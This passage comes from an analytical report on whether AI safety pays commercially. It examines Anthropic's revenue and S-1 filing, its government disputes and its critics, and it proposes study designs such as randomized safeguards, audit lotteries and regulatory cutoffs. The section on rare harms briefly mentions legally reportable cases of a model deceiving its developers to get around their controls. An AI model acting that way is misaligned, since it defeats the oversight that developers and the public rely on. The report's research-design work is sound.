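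Business buyers have more at stake, because an AI failure can expose them to lawsuits or stop their work. *Proof Before Premium*, a survey of 558 respondents by the software marketplace G2, found that 66% said they would pay only a modest premium for AI, and only if the seller could justify it. Another 14% said they would pay more for clearly superior AI, and 14% would refuse any premium. Buyers in related G2 research gave efficiency as their main reason for paying more. These answers don't show what buyers would pay for an audit or a safer model, or what they actually spend.

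Lee (2026), writing for the research firm Gartner in *AI Vendor Race*, tells technology companies that guardrails, meaning controls that limit what an AI system can do, will help them close sales faster. This is plausible, since a buyer's legal and security teams can hold up a purchase. But vendors with better guardrails may also have better products or more experienced sales staff, so faster sales wouldn't show that the guardrails were responsible. Lee also reports that technology chief executives rank AI security and risk as the least urgent of their strategic priorities. They may have found that guardrails bring in little business, or they may be overlooking a profitable practice, as the textile firms did.

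## The commercial record of frontier AI companies

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is the best-known example of a company that seems to profit from safety. Seven former OpenAI employees founded it in 2020, partly because they thought OpenAI emphasised commercial products too much. *Anthropic is all in on ‘AI safety’* (Kahn, 2025) describes how the company then became a favourite supplier of big businesses.

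Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Kahn that the company had found "synergies" between its safety research and building models that businesses want, because businesses value trust and reliability. He also thinks that selling to businesses gives a company better incentives than selling advertising, which rewards addictive products. Daniela Amodei, the company's president and Dario's sister, cited more ordinary commercial strengths, such as using computing power efficiently and offering smaller, cheaper models for simple tasks.

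Some customers do mention safety. Nick Johnston, who manages technology partnerships at the software company Salesforce, said that its customers, especially in finance and health care, had pushed it to work more closely with Anthropic because they felt Claude was more secure than its competitors. Kahn adds that independent safety tests supported this view. Johnston's account is useful evidence because banks and hospitals have good reasons to care about security, but it is second-hand and doesn't show how many customers felt this way or how much they spent.

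Kate Jensen, who runs Anthropic's business in the Americas, said that many customers prefer Claude because they trust it to work, meaning that it follows instructions and rarely makes things up. Jensen was describing product reliability, and Salesforce's customers were talking about security. A business could pay for both without caring whether Anthropic reduces the chance of a catastrophe.

### Revenue and market share

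Anthropic's sales have grown very fast. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, gives figures from the company's pre-IPO filings. The first-quarter figures below are the first-half figures minus the second-quarter figures.

| | Third quarter 2025 | First quarter 2026 | Second quarter 2026 | Third quarter 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $1.4 billion | $4.7 billion | $11.6 billion | $17.0 billion |
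| Operating profit | not given here | −$1.7 billion | +$1.0 billion | −$0.6 billion |

Most of this growth seems to have come from existing customers. Anthropic reported that by September 2026, the customers it had a year earlier were spending about nine times as much, while its total revenue had grown about twelvefold. If the two figures cover the same period and kinds of customer, roughly three-quarters of revenue came from businesses that already used Claude a year earlier. A reputation for safety could help win customers, but it is a less natural explanation for a ninefold increase in their spending. It could still contribute if customers who trust Claude give it more sensitive work.

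Anthropic's profit depends heavily on how you measure it. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports a net loss of $23.3 billion for the quarter, mostly from an accounting charge on convertible notes, but an operating loss of only $567 million. On the company's own adjusted measure, which excludes share-based pay and charitable donations, it made a profit of about $2.5 billion. The operating loss came mainly from $5 billion of computing power rented at short notice and $2 billion of charges for matching employees' donations. A gain or loss of $100 million from safety work would be hard to detect among items this large.

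The market-share figures are less reliable. In 2025, Menlo Ventures published survey data that gave Anthropic roughly a third of the business market, OpenAI 25%, and Google about a fifth. Menlo has invested in Anthropic, so it benefits if the company looks like the market leader. OpenAI disputed the numbers and pointed out that it had more than 1 million business customers, while Anthropic had about 300,000.

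Both could be right. If Menlo's shares measure spending, Anthropic's average customer would have had to spend more than four times as much as OpenAI's. Figures that the two companies gave their investors that summer also put Anthropic ahead, with $3.1 billion of revenue from businesses that build on its models, compared with $2.9 billion for OpenAI. That 7% lead is much smaller than the gap in Menlo's survey, and the figures cover only one way of selling to businesses.

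### Other reasons to buy Claude

Kahn also gives several reasons for Anthropic's success that have little to do with safety. Claude had led almost all public tests of coding ability, and a coding tool that Anthropic released in February 2025 attracted many more users. Amazon committed to invest $8 billion in Anthropic and built Claude into its cloud service, the world's largest, so companies could easily use it with data they already stored there.

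A comparison between a few AI companies can't separate these reasons. Suppose three companies score 3, 2 and 1 for safety, and their sales grow by 60%, 40% and 20%. Each point of safety then seems to add 20 percentage points of growth. But if the companies also score 3, 2 and 1 for coding, the figures would be the same if coding added 20 points and safety added nothing, or if each added 10. The real companies also differ in their prices, their customers and when they released their models. There are fewer leading developers than plausible explanations, so many explanations would fit the data perfectly.

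Individual buyers' choices are more informative. Figma, which makes design software, chose Claude for a product that writes code but kept using OpenAI's and Google's models for other features. Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI, switched to Claude for work on spreadsheets and presentations because it found Claude better at them. Performance can explain why one buyer chooses Claude for some tasks and not others, whereas Anthropic's general reputation for safety is the same for every task. Safety might still help a supplier get onto the shortlist, which these examples wouldn't reveal.

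Comparing Anthropic with itself over time has similar problems. Its quarterly growth fell from 144% to 47% in the third quarter of 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes the slowdown to models that users liked less, a strong release from OpenAI and issues with data retention. If that is mostly right, buyers responded to product quality within months, while Anthropic was still well known for safety.

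Kahn described rivals' models as considerably cheaper than Claude in late 2025 but thought most businesses would pay more for even slightly better accuracy on essential tasks. Nolan reports that price cuts and discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue growth between the second and third quarters of 2026 by about $600 million. Anthropic sells accuracy, coding skill and security together, so a premium price doesn't show which of them buyers are paying for.

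### Safeguards that interrupt customers

Some safety measures make a product more annoying to use. In September 2026, OpenAI warned that safeguards on its Astra model might mistake legitimate work for misuse and slow or stop it, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). Anthropic promised that its new models would interrupt users less often, with 85% fewer interventions on medical and biological questions and, for some users, roughly 60% fewer per session on cybersecurity.

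So Anthropic, which had the stronger reputation for safety, was competing partly on having fewer visible safeguards. This suggests that interruptions reduce sales, but it doesn't show that Anthropic made its models less safe. Suppose 100 out of every 100,000 requests are dangerous. A filter that stops 90 of them and 2% of harmless requests will stop 2,088 requests, 96% of them harmless. A more accurate filter could reduce that total by 85% and still stop the same 90 dangerous requests. A looser filter could achieve the same reduction but miss more dangerous requests, and customers would find it hard to tell the difference.

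Better filters are therefore one of the more promising candidates for a profitable safety investment. A company that stops the same misuse while blocking fewer legitimate requests also makes its product more convenient.

Google DeepMind and xAI provide little evidence on profit because each belongs to a larger company. Google's parent earns most of its money from advertising. SpaceX, which owns xAI, raised $75 billion when it went public in June 2026, close to the record $81.3 billion that Anthropic raised in November, as CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reports. But SpaceX also sells rocket launches and satellite internet, so the amount it raised is almost no evidence of whether xAI's approach to safety has been profitable.

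### What Anthropic told investors

Companies that want to sell shares to the US public must first publish a detailed account of their business and its risks. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, describes the company as a public benefit corporation. This kind of company has to balance shareholders' financial interests with those of other people it affects and with a stated purpose, which for Anthropic is the responsible development of AI. A trust whose members have no financial stake in the company can elect a majority of the board.

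Investors who expected this structure to reduce profits should have offered less for the shares. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested in June that some might. PitchBook (2026), which analyses private companies, scored Anthropic's governance at 8.0 before the filing but thought the score could range from 5.5 to 8.5, the widest range on its scorecard. The shares closed 17% above the offer price on their first day, even though US share indexes had hit seven-month lows (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). This rise doesn't settle whether investors paid less because of the structure, since new shares often jump on the first day because the offer price was set low, and nobody can observe what investors would have paid for the same company with an ordinary structure.

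Lansing (2026), in *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules*, quotes a warning from the filing's list of risks that any safety incident could be "significantly damaging to our business". If so, preventing incidents is worth something to shareholders. But the same sentence covers incidents that are only "perceived" and those for which the company is not at fault, so Anthropic could spend heavily on real safety and still suffer the loss.

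Other passages describe safety as a commercial disadvantage. Anthropic told investors that the rules it campaigns for could slow its growth relative to competitors. It also said that regulators had already used its disclosures to justify scrutinizing it more closely than less transparent competitors, and might do so again. In *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*, Stanciuc (2026) lists other possible consequences of Anthropic's public positions, including investigations, worse treatment in government contracts and visa trouble for its staff.

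Commercial pressure could also weaken safety. According to *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026), Anthropic says its success depends largely on having the best models and admits that their abilities may advance faster than its safety measures.

Anthropic doubts that even the whole insurance industry could cover a catastrophic AI incident (Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). If no insurer offers such cover, developers cannot earn lower premiums by making a catastrophe less likely.

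Shareholders can sue a company that hid an important risk, so its lawyers have good reason to list anything that might go wrong. Anthropic's risk section is 69,800 words long, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, points out that the company also warns that its public statements about AI risks could be used against it in court. A sentence saying that safety "could" reduce growth is therefore weak evidence that Anthropic expects it to. The statement that regulators have already used its disclosures against it is stronger, because it describes something that happened.

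Chakravorti mainly criticizes the filing for covering how AI could hurt Anthropic's shareholders but not how Anthropic's products could hurt everyone else. This omission is normal in a document for investors, but it means the filing can only be evidence about the private return on safety.

Mowshowitz, who read the filing closely, thinks Anthropic played down both the danger of AI and its own willingness to pay for safety to sound like a normal company. If that reading is right, Anthropic presents safety as a selling point to customers but is more guarded about it with investors.

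### The events of 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic refused to let the US military use its models for all lawful purposes, which would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. President Trump then told all federal agencies to stop using the company's technology, and the Department of War labelled it a "supply-chain risk". In August, a federal district court largely sided with Anthropic, ruling that the government had retaliated against the company for its speech. A divided appeals panel upheld the label in September, and Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case.

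This is the clearest case of an AI company losing business over a principled stand, since Anthropic lost government customers. Nolan reports that Anthropic also warned that the dispute might lead other customers to delay purchases or demand extra contract protections. But the total cost is unknown. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Files Confidentially for IPO in Race With OpenAI* (2026) reports that investors valued the company at $965 billion in late May, more than OpenAI for the first time. Its valuation had been $183 billion in late 2025. If the dispute had reduced its value by 10%, it would otherwise have been worth about $1,070 billion, a difference too small to detect in a fivefold rise.

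The dispute may also have attracted customers. Downloads of the Claude app surged on Apple's App Store afterwards, which suggests that some people wanted to support the company. Others may have first heard of Claude through the publicity around its fight with the president. The effect on revenue was probably limited. Kedrosky (2026), in *Post-Noise Notes on the Anthropic S-1*, estimates that about 80% of revenue in the first half of 2026 came from customers who pay by usage, so app subscriptions can't have provided more than about a fifth. New users were also responding to a stand on surveillance and weapons, which is weak evidence of whether they would pay for more testing.

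In the same month, Anthropic dropped a commitment central to its reputation. The 2023 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling dangerous models, promised to pause development if its models became too capable for it to keep safe. Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, a critical blog post, describes how the new version replaced this promise with goals that the company publishes and grades itself on.

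Revenue more than doubled in the following quarter, but that does not show whether customers valued the promise. Anthropic weakened one commitment and publicly defended another within a few weeks, so customers gained over the second could have replaced any lost over the first. Improvements in its models could also have hidden both effects.

The decision is more revealing than the sales that followed. Mowshowitz reads the filing to mean that Anthropic won't slow down on its own and wants the whole industry to slow down together. This is fairly good evidence that Anthropic expects to lose money by pausing alone, since a company that expected to profit from doing so wouldn't need its rivals to join in. Anthropic could be wrong, as the Indian textile firms were about quality control, but it knows far more about its own customers and competitors than outsiders do.

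The last episode began on 12 June, when the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. The models were available again on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). Because Anthropic didn't choose the timing, the withdrawal could in principle show what it costs a developer to keep a model off the market for safety reasons.

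Quarterly accounts are too coarse to measure that cost. Suppose the two models normally brought in 30% of revenue and customers bought nothing else while they were unavailable. Losing them for 19 days would reduce a 91-day quarter's revenue by about 6%, but revenue in that quarter rose by 144%. Many customers probably switched to Anthropic's older models, which would reduce the loss. The episode is also weak evidence of retaliation against a safety-minded company, because OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

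### Critics of Anthropic's safety reputation

All of this assumes that Anthropic is safer than its competitors. On 18 November 2026, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026) reports that the signatories included the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker. They accused Anthropic of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and the organisers also cited its abandoned promise to pause.

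The filing gives the critics some support. Mowshowitz describes self-improving AI as the core of Anthropic's business plan, and says the company expects to lose to its rivals without it. According to an amendment from 2 November, the company may soon meet its own policy's definition of dramatically faster progress caused by AI. This doesn't show that Anthropic is less safe than OpenAI, Google DeepMind or xAI, which are also trying to build more capable systems, though even the safest company in the industry may not be safe.

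Lansing thinks that openness about risk is also good publicity, because it makes the company look trustworthy to a suspicious public. Lansing notes that Anthropic opposed SB 1047, a California safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, and later endorsed a much weaker one. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, has instead accused Anthropic of exaggerating dangers to win support for rules that it is best placed to follow. If Sacks is right, part of Anthropic's private return on safety comes from raising competitors' costs more than its own. Anthropic told investors that such rules could slow its own growth, which could be true even if Sacks is right.

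These disputes matter for the claim that the market rewards safe AI, because buyers can mostly see a developer's reputation rather than its chance of causing a disaster. Even if someone proved that Anthropic's reputation had brought in billions of dollars, a competitor might get the same benefit more cheaply through better publicity.

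## Study designs that could show whether AI safety pays

We can't tell from Anthropic's record whether safety raises profits, because its safeguards, models and prices kept changing at the same time. A convincing study would need one safety measure to change while everything else stayed the same on average, either through a lottery or through an event that no company chose. The researchers would also have to say in advance what result would count against the claim that safety raises profits.

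To be testable, the claim that AI safety pays must specify a safety measure, a financial outcome, a group of companies and a period, because changing any of them could change the answer. For example, a study could test whether paying outsiders to check AI agents for security flaws before release raises return on assets by at least 1 percentage point a year, after subtracting the cost of the checks, at software companies with 50 to 500 employees over three years.

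A statistically insignificant result would count against this claim only if its confidence interval were narrow enough to exclude a gain of 1 point. An interval from −0.6 to +0.4 points would exclude it, but one from −2 to +3 points would mean only that the study was too small.

### How many firms a study needs

Researchers can work out the necessary size before they start. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect at the 5% significance level, a study that compares two equal groups needs about

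n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ²/δ²

firms in each group. Here σ is the standard deviation of the outcome and δ is the size of the effect. The 1.96 comes from the 5% level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance. If return on assets has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, detecting a 1-point effect takes about 1,570 firms per group. Detecting half a point takes four times as many.

For events that either happen or don't, the formula becomes

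n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the chances of the event in the two groups. If oversight cuts the yearly chance of a serious incident from 2% to 1%, a study needs about 2,300 firm-years per group, which could mean 770 firms followed for three years. Even then it would expect only about 46 incidents in one group and 23 in the other.

A study can use fewer firms if it adjusts for each firm's return on assets in the previous year. If that figure has a correlation of 0.7 with this year's, the adjustment removes about half of the variance, and the study needs 800 firms per group instead of 1,570.

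Such adjustments will not help a study that compares only the companies building the most advanced models. With ten developers in each group, the smallest effect it could reliably detect is about 13 percentage points. Researchers therefore have to look for larger samples, either inside one big company or among the many smaller firms that use AI.

### Different safeguards for different customers

A developer could randomly give some of its business customers its standard safeguards and others stricter ones, such as requiring an AI agent to ask a person for confirmation before it sends money or deletes files. The developer would compare the two groups' renewals, spending and harmful incidents for at least a year, long enough for most customers to decide whether to renew.

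This design has plenty of statistical power. If 90% of customers normally renew, detecting a fall to 89% takes about 14,700 customers per group, and Anthropic already had about 300,000 business customers in 2025. Spending is harder to compare because a few very large customers can dominate the average. To limit this problem, the developer could group customers by size and randomly assign them within each group.

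An experiment should assign whole companies to either the stricter or the normal version of the AI, since employees with the stricter version might otherwise borrow a colleague's account. It should only add safeguards to the normal level, because removing protection against, say, weapons research could cause the harm the experiment was meant to measure.

The experiment's biggest limitation is that it would miss the effects of reputation, because both groups of customers would have heard the same things about the company. Stricter safeguards might lose a developer 1% of its revenue by annoying customers but gain it 3% by making it known as the safest supplier, and the experiment would find only the 1% loss. To measure part of the gain, the developer could describe its safeguards to a random half of potential customers and compare how many in each half sign up. Neither experiment would measure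 the cost of a public scandal, which would also affect both groups.

The necessary data include usage logs, contracts and the cost of handling complaints. Only the developer has these, so outsiders would need its cooperation.

### Oversight in a random order

A large bank or retailer that plans to introduce AI oversight everywhere can still estimate its effect by randomizing the order in which business units start. With 40 units, it could draw lots so that ten start every six months. Researchers would compare units that have started only with units still waiting. This avoids comparisons with units that started earlier, a problem that affected studies of staggered board reforms. Managers should be more willing to agree because no unit misses out permanently.

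Forty units are too few to detect an effect on profit smaller than about 9 percentage points, assuming 20 in each group and the same 10-point standard deviation. The company could instead measure errors in AI-assisted customer cases, which happen often, or the time a project takes to reach the market.

But cases in the same unit share managers and software, so, like the Norwegian companies, they provide less information than the same number of independent cases would. If each of 20 units handles 1,000 cases and any two cases in a unit have a correlation of 0.01, the 20,000 cases provide only about as much information as 1,800 independent ones. Adding units would help far more than adding cases to the existing units.

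The main threat is copying between units. A manager who hears about a useful AI review may adopt it early, just as management practices spread within the Indian textile firms, so researchers should record what each unit actually does. Someone outside the programme should count the errors, for the same reason that the California study avoided firms' own injury logs.

### Free audits by lottery

Smaller firms are numerous enough for a study of profit. A government or insurer could offer free AI audits to randomly chosen firms and compare the profits of all firms that received an offer with the profits of those that didn't. The first group would have to include firms that turned the offer down, since firms that accept may be better managed.

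The study needs many more firms if some refuse the audit they are offered. If the offer raises the share of firms with an audit from 10% to 50%, a 1-point benefit from an audit becomes an average difference of only 0.4 points between the groups, and the required sample rises from 1,570 to about 9,800 firms per group. Researchers can avoid most of this increase by first asking which firms want an audit, then drawing lots among them to decide which get one now and which wait two years. The result would then apply only to firms that want an audit, although these may be the firms that most need the answer.

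An audit changes nothing unless the firm acts on it. The researchers would have to record which problems the auditors found, which ones the firm fixed, and what the repairs cost. They should also subtract the market price of an audit from any gain, because firms would have to pay for audits outside the study. Tax and payroll records would be better than surveys for measuring the results, since firms that liked the audit may be more likely to respond to a survey.

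### Laws with cutoffs and start dates

Close shareholder votes on AI are too rare to provide a natural experiment, but several new laws could provide one because they apply only to some companies or start on different dates.

| Law | Who it covers | Start date |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Developers of models trained with over 10²⁶ operations, with extra duties at $500 million in yearly revenue | 1 January 2026 |
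| New York's RAISE Act | The same cutoffs | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois's AI Safety Measures Act | Large developers of such models | 1 January 2027, with yearly audits from 2028 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk uses | Sellers and users of AI for purposes such as sorting job applications | 2 December 2027 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk AI in regulated products | For example, AI used in robot-assisted surgery | 2 August 2028 |

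DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025) reports that California's governor signed SB 53 in September 2025. New York later amended its law to resemble California's, according to DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Under the New York law, all developers above the computing cutoff must publish basic information about each model and report critical safety incidents. Those with revenue of at least $500 million must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and summarise their risk assessments.

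A regression discontinuity study like the one in Korea would be hard to run at the revenue cutoff, because very few companies both train such large models and earn close to $500 million. Those companies may also move away from the cutoff quickly. A company growing as fast as Anthropic, whose revenue rose about twelvefold in a year, would go from $100 million to $500 million in about eight months.

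Developers can also stay below the computing cutoff by training a slightly smaller model, so a cluster of models just below 10²⁶ operations would be a warning sign. Voluntary adoption is another problem. Black and colleagues found that some mid-sized Korean companies voluntarily adopted reforms meant for large ones, and that this became more common between 2000 and 2004. If small AI developers likewise publish safety frameworks to impress customers, the difference in safety practices at the cutoff will shrink.

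The different start dates in the three states are of limited use for comparing companies, because the same developers sell their models in all three. Hardly any company is subject to the New York law but not the Californian one. DWT's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says the three laws have effectively created a national standard. Developers in a state without such a law therefore cannot serve as an unaffected comparison group.

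The effect on profit is also likely to be tiny. New York's fines for missing or inaccurate reports start at $1 million and rise to $3 million for repeat violations. Anthropic took in $3 million about every 23 minutes in the third quarter of 2026. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* describes all three laws as centred on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, so they mostly require companies to disclose what they do. Anthropic had already published its own safety framework in 2023.

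Illinois goes further and will require developers there to hire an independent auditor every year, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). This change is less informative than it could be because the biggest developers already plan to hire auditors.

The EU's rules for high-risk AI are more promising because they depend on what a system is for, so they affect many more firms. The European Commission's *AI Act* lists CV-sorting software and systems that decide who gets credit among the high-risk uses. Researchers could compare sellers of CV-sorting software with sellers of similar software for sorting sales enquiries, before and after December 2027. They would need accounts for each product line, because a large software company may sell both.

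A slump in hiring could ruin this comparison, since it would hurt only the first group. Companies also had years to prepare, so some of the costs and benefits will appear before the rules apply. Researchers should examine each year separately and include several kinds of regulated software, so that a downturn in one industry doesn't determine the result. The eight months between the EU's two start dates are less useful because they don't cover a full financial year, and because companies that sell hiring software have little in common with those that make surgical robots.

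The EU also postponed the high-risk rules. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), one reason was that the bodies writing the technical standards had missed deadlines in April and August 2025. If investors expected the rules to make sellers of high-risk AI more profitable, perhaps because buyers would trust them more, the sellers' shares should have fallen when a delay became likely. An event study could test this by treating the sellers as one portfolio, as in the Norwegian case. The day would be hard to choose because investors probably learned of the delay gradually, well before the EU adopted it on 29 May 2026.

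ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation* adds that the 2026 changes simplify smaller organisations' obligations. That could create another cutoff to study, but the EU's standard definition of a small or medium-sized company also affects who can get various kinds of public support.

The American laws may not last long enough for a study. A presidential order directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws they consider too burdensome, and DWT thinks those of New York and California could be prime targets. If a court unexpectedly ruled against one of them, researchers could use the date for an event study, but the expected gain or loss would be too small to detect in the share price of a company like Alphabet.

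### Insurers' prices and exclusions

An insurer that covers AI failures has to estimate how much a safety measure reduces claims, and it loses money if it overestimates. If a control cuts a firm's yearly chance of a $10 million claim from 3% to 2%, expected claims fall by $100,000 a year. Competition among insurers should then lower the firm's premium by about that much. If the control costs $60,000 a year, the firm would save about $40,000 a year from the lower premium alone.

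In *AI Governance through Markets*, Moreira Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025) propose insurance as one of several ways for markets to reward safer AI. They point to cyber insurance, where insurers charge firms with good security less and may refuse to cover firms without it. They argue for such a market but don't test whether discounts make AI safer or firms richer.

An insurer's discount for firms that install a control is limited evidence that the control works, because those firms may be more careful in general. The insurer could then profit from offering the discount even if the control did nothing. To test the control itself, an insurer could offer to pay for it at a randomly chosen half of its policyholders, then compare later claims between the two halves. Because incidents are rare, this would require many policyholders, just as other studies of rare incidents require thousands of firm-years.

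Insurers' exclusions of AI liability could provide a natural experiment. When an insurer introduces one, each firm keeps its cover until its policy is up for renewal. A firm that renews in January would therefore bear its own AI losses six months before one that renews in July, and most firms probably chose their renewal date long before they used AI. Researchers could compare how much the two groups spend on safety and how many incidents they have. The design would fail if firms could easily buy the same cover elsewhere, so researchers would need details of all the firms' policies.

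Premiums also show why average profit may be too narrow an outcome. Moreira Tomei and colleagues value a risky investment as

risk-adjusted value = E(X) − λ·σ(X),

where E(X) is the average return, σ(X) is its standard deviation and λ is how strongly the firm dislikes risk. Take a control that costs $1.2 million a year and cuts the chance of a $100 million loss from 2% to 1%. On average the firm loses $0.2 million by buying it. But the standard deviation falls from $14 million to about $10 million, which a firm with a λ of 0.1 values at $0.4 million, so the control is worth buying. A study should say beforehand whether it will count this benefit.

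Insurers may not yet know enough to price AI risks accurately. Moreira Tomei and colleagues note that AI systems are hard to inspect and that many companies rely on the same underlying models, so one flaw could produce claims across whole industries. Insurers therefore can't treat customers of the same model as separate risks, nor can researchers count them as independent observations.

### Why the new auditors make a poor test

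On 3 December 2026 the White House published dates by which six companies have agreed to strengthen their oversight. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX will each form a safety team and hire an outside auditor by 31 December, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). They are to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 and aim to hold a board committee meeting on compliance by then. The commitments are voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

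Comparing the companies' profits before and after they get an auditor would not show the auditor's effect. All six will get one at the same time, so there will be no similar company without an auditor to compare them with. New models, price cuts and the general state of the AI market will also affect their profits far more than an auditor will.

Microsoft and Amazon would be a flawed comparison group for the signatories. Their leaders attended the September lunch at which the chief executives agreed the accord behind these commitments, but neither company signed it, according to The Next Web's *Zuckerberg drafted Trump’s AI accord, but Microsoft and Amazon didn’t sign* (2026). Their reasons for not signing may be related to their prospects. The signatories also had a say in the terms, since Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote the draft. And Amazon has invested in Anthropic and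 Microsoft in OpenAI, so if auditors made those two developers more valuable, the comparison companies would gain as well.

Eight companies would be too few even if the White House had chosen among them at random. There are only 28 ways to choose two companies out of eight, so the most extreme result possible would occur by chance about 3.6% of the time, and anything less extreme would miss the usual 5% threshold.

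The same problem makes it hard to measure whether evaluators who work inside AI companies raise profits. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, would get access similar to an employee's. OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). Anthropic and OpenAI chose both the evaluators and the timing, so if they later do well, the cause could be whatever led them to invite scrutiny rather than the scrutiny itself.

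Google and Meta would not be a clean comparison group here either. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot in which Google, Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI all gave METR access to their most capable internal models.

The new auditors could still support a better study. An auditor can't examine all of a company's AI systems at once, so each company could draw lots to decide which go first. Researchers would then compare incidents and delays at the audited systems with those at systems still waiting.

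### When the harm is too rare to count

None of these designs can directly measure whether safety measures prevent catastrophes. If a safety measure cut a developer's yearly chance of causing one from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000, a study would need about 47,000 developer-years per group to detect the change. With five developers in each group, that would take more than 9,000 years.

Researchers therefore have to use outcomes that occur more often, and lesser incidents are the most obvious choice. Most of the critical safety incidents defined in New York's law involve death, injury or a catastrophe that has already begun to cause harm. But developers must also report when a model deceives them to get around their controls, outside a test designed to produce such behaviour, if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. These reports could reveal near misses.

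Fewer incidents don't always mean a lower risk of catastrophe. A filter might stop thousands of clumsy attempts at misuse but none of the few skilled ones that could kill many people. Researchers would need separate evidence that the incidents they count have the same causes as a catastrophe would, for example from tests in which experts try to defeat the safeguards. To calculate the company's return from fewer incidents, they would also need to know its loss per incident and the cost of the measure.

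Contract wins affect profit more directly. A developer could include an audit report in a random half of its bids and leave it out of the rest unless the buyer asks for it. If it normally wins 20% of bids, it would need about 1,100 bids per group to detect a rise to 25%. This would be one of the cheapest experiments, but it would measure only the value of having a report, because a lenient audit that produced an equally impressive one might win just as many contracts.

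Some of the financial return from AI safety could also come from staff retention, because some researchers may prefer to work for a developer they consider careful. If replacing a researcher costs $500,000, a policy that keeps ten more of them each year saves $5 million. A company-wide policy affects everyone at once, so a study would have to compare teams that came under new oversight at different times. It should also record pay rises and rivals' job offers, since both affect retention.

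Premiums add the judgement of someone with money at stake, but only for losses that insurers agree to cover, which may not include catastrophes.

### Preregistration, placebo outcomes and access to data

Preregistration makes it harder for researchers to try different outcomes and methods until a result looks significant. They publish a dated plan before they see the results, naming the main outcome, the sample, the method and the result that would count against the claim. They can still explore the data afterwards, as long as they say which tests they had planned.

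The plan should also account for the number of tests. If researchers want to claim success when any one of four outcomes improves, one simple correction is to test each at the 1.25% level instead of 5%. The earlier study of return on assets would then need about 2,230 firms per group instead of 1,570. Researchers can avoid this increase by choosing one main outcome.

The choice of method matters as much in studies of laws. Black and colleagues got different answers from different methods, and they warn that this increases the risk that researchers will report whichever method gives a significant result. Where no cutoff is available, they suggest taking a finding seriously only if it appears in a year-by-year difference-in-differences comparison and with at least one other method. Researchers could commit to both methods in advance.

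A placebo outcome is something that the safety measure shouldn't affect. In the EU study, it could be the profit that makers of hiring software earn from products without AI. If profit on the regulated products rises by 2 points after the rules start and profit on the other products rises by 1.5, most of the apparent benefit probably has another cause. Researchers can also pretend that the rules began two years earlier and check that they find no effect from that date. Both checks need enough data, since a small study will often miss a real problem.

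Getting data may be the hardest part of these studies. New York opened its registration site for large developers in November 2026 and will publish a list of those that register, so researchers will know which companies the extra duties cover. But Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) notes that incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law. From 2028 the state will produce a yearly summary that combines incidents and removes names. The bill that became California's law requires similar anonymous reports by 1 January 2027, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*. Researchers could use such summaries to count incidents across the industry but couldn't tell whether companies with better safeguards had fewer of them.

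Companies could share more, but they have an interest in which results are published. The agreements with embedded evaluators offer a partial model. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, though it can require narrow redactions, while OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay. Before a study of profit began, the developer would need to make a similar promise not to block publication, because it might want to withhold a finding that its safeguards were losing money. Regulators could also let approved researchers match named incident reports to company accounts in a secure facility. Some statistical agencies already give researchers access to confidential business records this way.
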